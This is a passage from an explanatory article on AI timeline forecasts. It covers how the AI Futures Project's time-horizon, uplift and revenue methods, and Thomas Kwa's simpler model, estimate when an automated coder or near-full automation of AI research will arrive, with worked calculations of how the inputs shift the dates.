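The new model first extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It then simulates how quickly the leading company will reach that amount.

The time horizon now depends on effective compute instead of the calendar. Each doubling takes d times as much progress as the one before, counted in tenfold increases of effective compute. If the next doubling takes D of these increases, then n doublings take

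D × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

This is the April rule, with d replacing 1 minus the shrink rate. Growth is exponential when d is 1. At d = 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the progress needed for the next doubling, compared with 10 times at April's value of 0.9.

Lifland's central value for d is a little over 0.9. He told AXRP that he based it on his blind estimates of difficulty but also gave some weight to how well the curve fits past horizons. He gave d a wide range, which he had not done in April.

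The second half of the model replaces the old research multiplier. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power, which coding labour can't replace. Lifland recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold.

Like Lifland's May 2025 update, the new model assumes diminishing returns to research. If AI doubles the speed of research, software progress is twice as fast at first. But the company then uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so progress slows again unless AI's help keeps growing. Lifland estimates how quickly discoveries get harder by starting the simulation in the 2010s and comparing its results with what actually happened.

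### Later dates despite more belief in acceleration

These changes moved the authors' median forecast for full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later, even though Lifland had doubled his probability of inherent superexponential growth to about 90%.

The authors explained the later date by running both models with Lifland's median inputs and the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The April time-horizon-extension method gives January 2027 on its superexponential curve and September 2028 on its exponential one. The new model gives December 2031. AI Futures Project divided the five years between the first and last of these dates roughly as follows:

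| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| New input estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

New measurements showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old inputs predicted, but this accounted for only 0.6 of the five years. Nearly all the rest came from rethinking how research works and how fast its inputs will grow.

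The forecast date moved later because the remodelling cut the estimated monthly progress. This outweighed the effect of a stronger belief in superexponential growth, which lowers the progress needed to reach a milestone. Both forecasts use a superexponential curve, so the delay doesn't come from abandoning it.

The 90% probability includes curves that hardly bend before an automated coder arrives, so some acceleration can be more likely even though the typical run accelerates less.

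Lifland still used his judgement to adjust his median from the new model for the automated coder, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had.

### What happens when d is 1

Readers can change d on the public website, and the hand calculation in the next table shows why this moves the date so far. The calculation starts from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the value both forecasters then used. Kokotajlo's horizon threshold for an automated coder was 3 work-years, and Lifland's was about 125. The results are in months and assume that progress continues at its late-2025 pace, with no extra help from AI and no slowdown.

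| | 3 work-years (Kokotajlo) | 125 work-years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.92 | 47 months (late 2029) | 55 months (mid-2030) |
| d = 1 | 75 months (early 2032) | 104 months (mid-2034) |

The top row is close to the full model's medians, which were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and late 2030 for Lifland. The bottom row is much too early, since the automated coder arrived in 2034 when Kokotajlo ran the full model with d set to 1. A reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, made the same change on the website and got 2042. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reported that changing d could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

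These runs are so late because the authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow sharply if highly capable AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s. Lifland told AXRP that investment can't keep growing at its recent rate. A run with d = 0.92 reaches the threshold before most of the slowdown, but a run with d = 1 still has several doublings left, and each takes longer than it would at today's pace. Lifland's far higher threshold leaves even more doublings to complete during the slowdown. The 2042 result probably reflects this, since the website at first showed his settings.

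The choice of curve therefore matters more in the new model than in the old one. It moved the April date by 20 months with median inputs, but it moves Kokotajlo's new date by about five years and can move Lifland's by more than ten. The effect is larger because strong help from AI used to bring forward the dates in the exponential runs, and the corrected model has much less of that help. This also explains part of the long tail in Lifland's December forecast, whose 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

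Kokotajlo doubted that setting d to 1 and changing nothing else was a fair test. He thinks of an AI's horizon as the task length beyond which hiring a person is the better choice, and he expects that horizon to become infinite. Someone who insists that growth is exponential must mean something else by "horizon" and might then choose a different threshold. This is a reasonable caution about the exact year, but the forecast still depends on d because there is no agreed way to adjust the threshold.

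He also tried an exponential with a doubling time of about 4 months, the pace he had seen since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning. That run put the automated coder in 2030, nearly as early as his superexponential run at 5.5 months. In December he leaned against treating the faster pace as the start of superexponential growth. Other benchmarks that he didn't expect to be superexponential had also sped up, and he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

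### The update of early 2026

The fast pace continued over the next three months, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The update lists four changes to the model. The authors switched to METR's new task set, added three recent AI models, and shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut his horizon threshold from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update doesn't quantify each change's effect, but the formula above gives a rough estimate for the last two. The next table again uses a d of 0.92 and a start of 30 minutes.

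| Doubling time | 3 work-years | 1 work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 47 months | 43 months |
| 4 months | 34 months | 32 months |

The shorter doubling time moves the forecast about a year earlier, and the lower threshold moves it only 2 or 3 months earlier. Together they account for 15 of the 18 months by which Kokotajlo's median moved. Lifland's median moved at least as far, although the update reports no change to his threshold. Lowering the threshold was the most obvious judgement call in the update, but it had a small effect. On an exponential curve, it would have moved the forecast 6 to 9 months earlier.

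The doubling time depends on both measurement and judgement. METR's switch to new tasks had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, and the authors' estimates fell by about as much. Some of the "new data" therefore came from measuring existing models in a new way. A forecaster who trusted only the models since 2024 could have chosen a doubling time below 3 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose different values from the same evidence, though only half a month apart.

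They also gave some weight to evidence that the simulation doesn't use directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the authors respect kept predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than the authors did.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to depend less on time horizons because people disagreed too much about which horizon an automated coder needs and how superexponential the trend is. With Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, they added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue. Each forecaster combines the results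 from all three methods, with most weight on uplift.

The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at a constant pace. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19/1) = 4.2 doublings

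At 5 months each, the roughly four remaining doublings take about 21 months and end in spring 2028. With so few doublings left, a changing doubling time has little effect on the date. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, the date would be less than 3 months earlier. Going from the roughly 3-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to Kokotajlo's one-year threshold takes 9.4 doublings. If the first of those takes 4 months, the same 8% reduction makes the date about 10 months earlier. The effect is larger for forecasters with higher thresholds.

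The full model includes some acceleration in uplift. The extra speed grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AI gets close to being able to do every coding task. The authors say this matters much less than superexponential growth in horizons, and the calculation supports them.

But the starting point now matters much more. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 |
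|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Each doubling takes 8% less time | 19 |

The low value of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. The high value of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Seven months earlier, the uplift in Anthropic's surveys was only 1.25. The extra speed rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

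These measurements are weak for such important inputs. An earlier METR experiment found that people consistently overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate it too, but argues that the growth rate is still informative unless their bias has been growing. The bias could easily grow if enthusiasm for the tools rises along with their quality. Controlled experiments are also getting harder to run. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland for AXRP, said that METR was still trying to measure uplift but no longer really could, because nobody wanted to give up using AI.

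The end point is less contentious for uplift than for time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to the full model's median of 32 adds less than 4 months. Raising the required horizon from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's earlier 125 years takes 7 doublings, which adds 28 months at a constant 4 months per doubling. Uplift is also closer to the forecast's subject, how much AI speeds up the work.

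In the revenue method, the forecasters assume that revenue grows exponentially with Epoch AI's capability index. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters have to guess how much the leading company will earn when it first has an automated coder, and how long the trend will last. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed 5- to 7-fold was a better estimate of the current rate because they expected a slowdown. Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to capability, such as changes in profit margins or in the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers.

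Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. He said he had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three with a date already in mind. The authors acknowledged that they might have favored their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for it.

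The August forecasts were slightly earlier than the spring ones. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% based on his own judgement. The authors also clarified that their dates now assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. They had been inconsistent about this before, so small differences between the August dates and earlier ones mean little.

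### Forecasts without inherent acceleration

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from METR's trend and assumes that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, an 80% horizon of one month comes 7 years later than it would if the trend continued. With a 7-month doubling time, the trend would reach that horizon around 2030, so the delay would move it to the late 2030s. The experimental evidence for this proportional link is limited, but if it holds, METR's exponential trend is itself an optimistic forecast for the 2030s.

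Kwa's model is much simpler than the AI Futures Model, with 8 inputs instead of 33, and leaves out time horizons. It instead tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the remaining tasks, and their speed limits the pace of the research as a whole, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. At 50% automation the factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100.

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that software was becoming 5 times as efficient each year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. He also assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 4 to 70 times as much effective compute. His median forecast for 99% automation was 2032.

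This result depends little on acceleration. In the middle of these ranges, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and f starts at 37.5%. If that growth rate continued, f would reach 99% in autumn 2031. The full model also includes faster research from automation, diminishing returns and a later slowdown in computing power, whose effects largely cancel out.

Kwa's date is for automating 99% of AI research, which covers more than coding, yet it is only about two years after Lifland's spring median for an automated coder. Someone who rejects superexponential growth in horizons can therefore still expect very capable AI in the early 2030s. Kwa suspected horizons were too poorly defined to determine d, and thought estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates. Lifland doubted they would narrow it much with the evidence then available.

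The two forecasts are only partly independent. Kwa built his model from the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours and took many of his inputs from other forecasts or from asking people. He also thought it probably couldn't be tested on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. His forecast and the one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* differ by several years, although neither assumes that longer horizons get easier to double. Much of that gap probably comes from different assumptions about software progress. Kwa expects it to stay fast as AI takes over research, even when growth in computing power slows.
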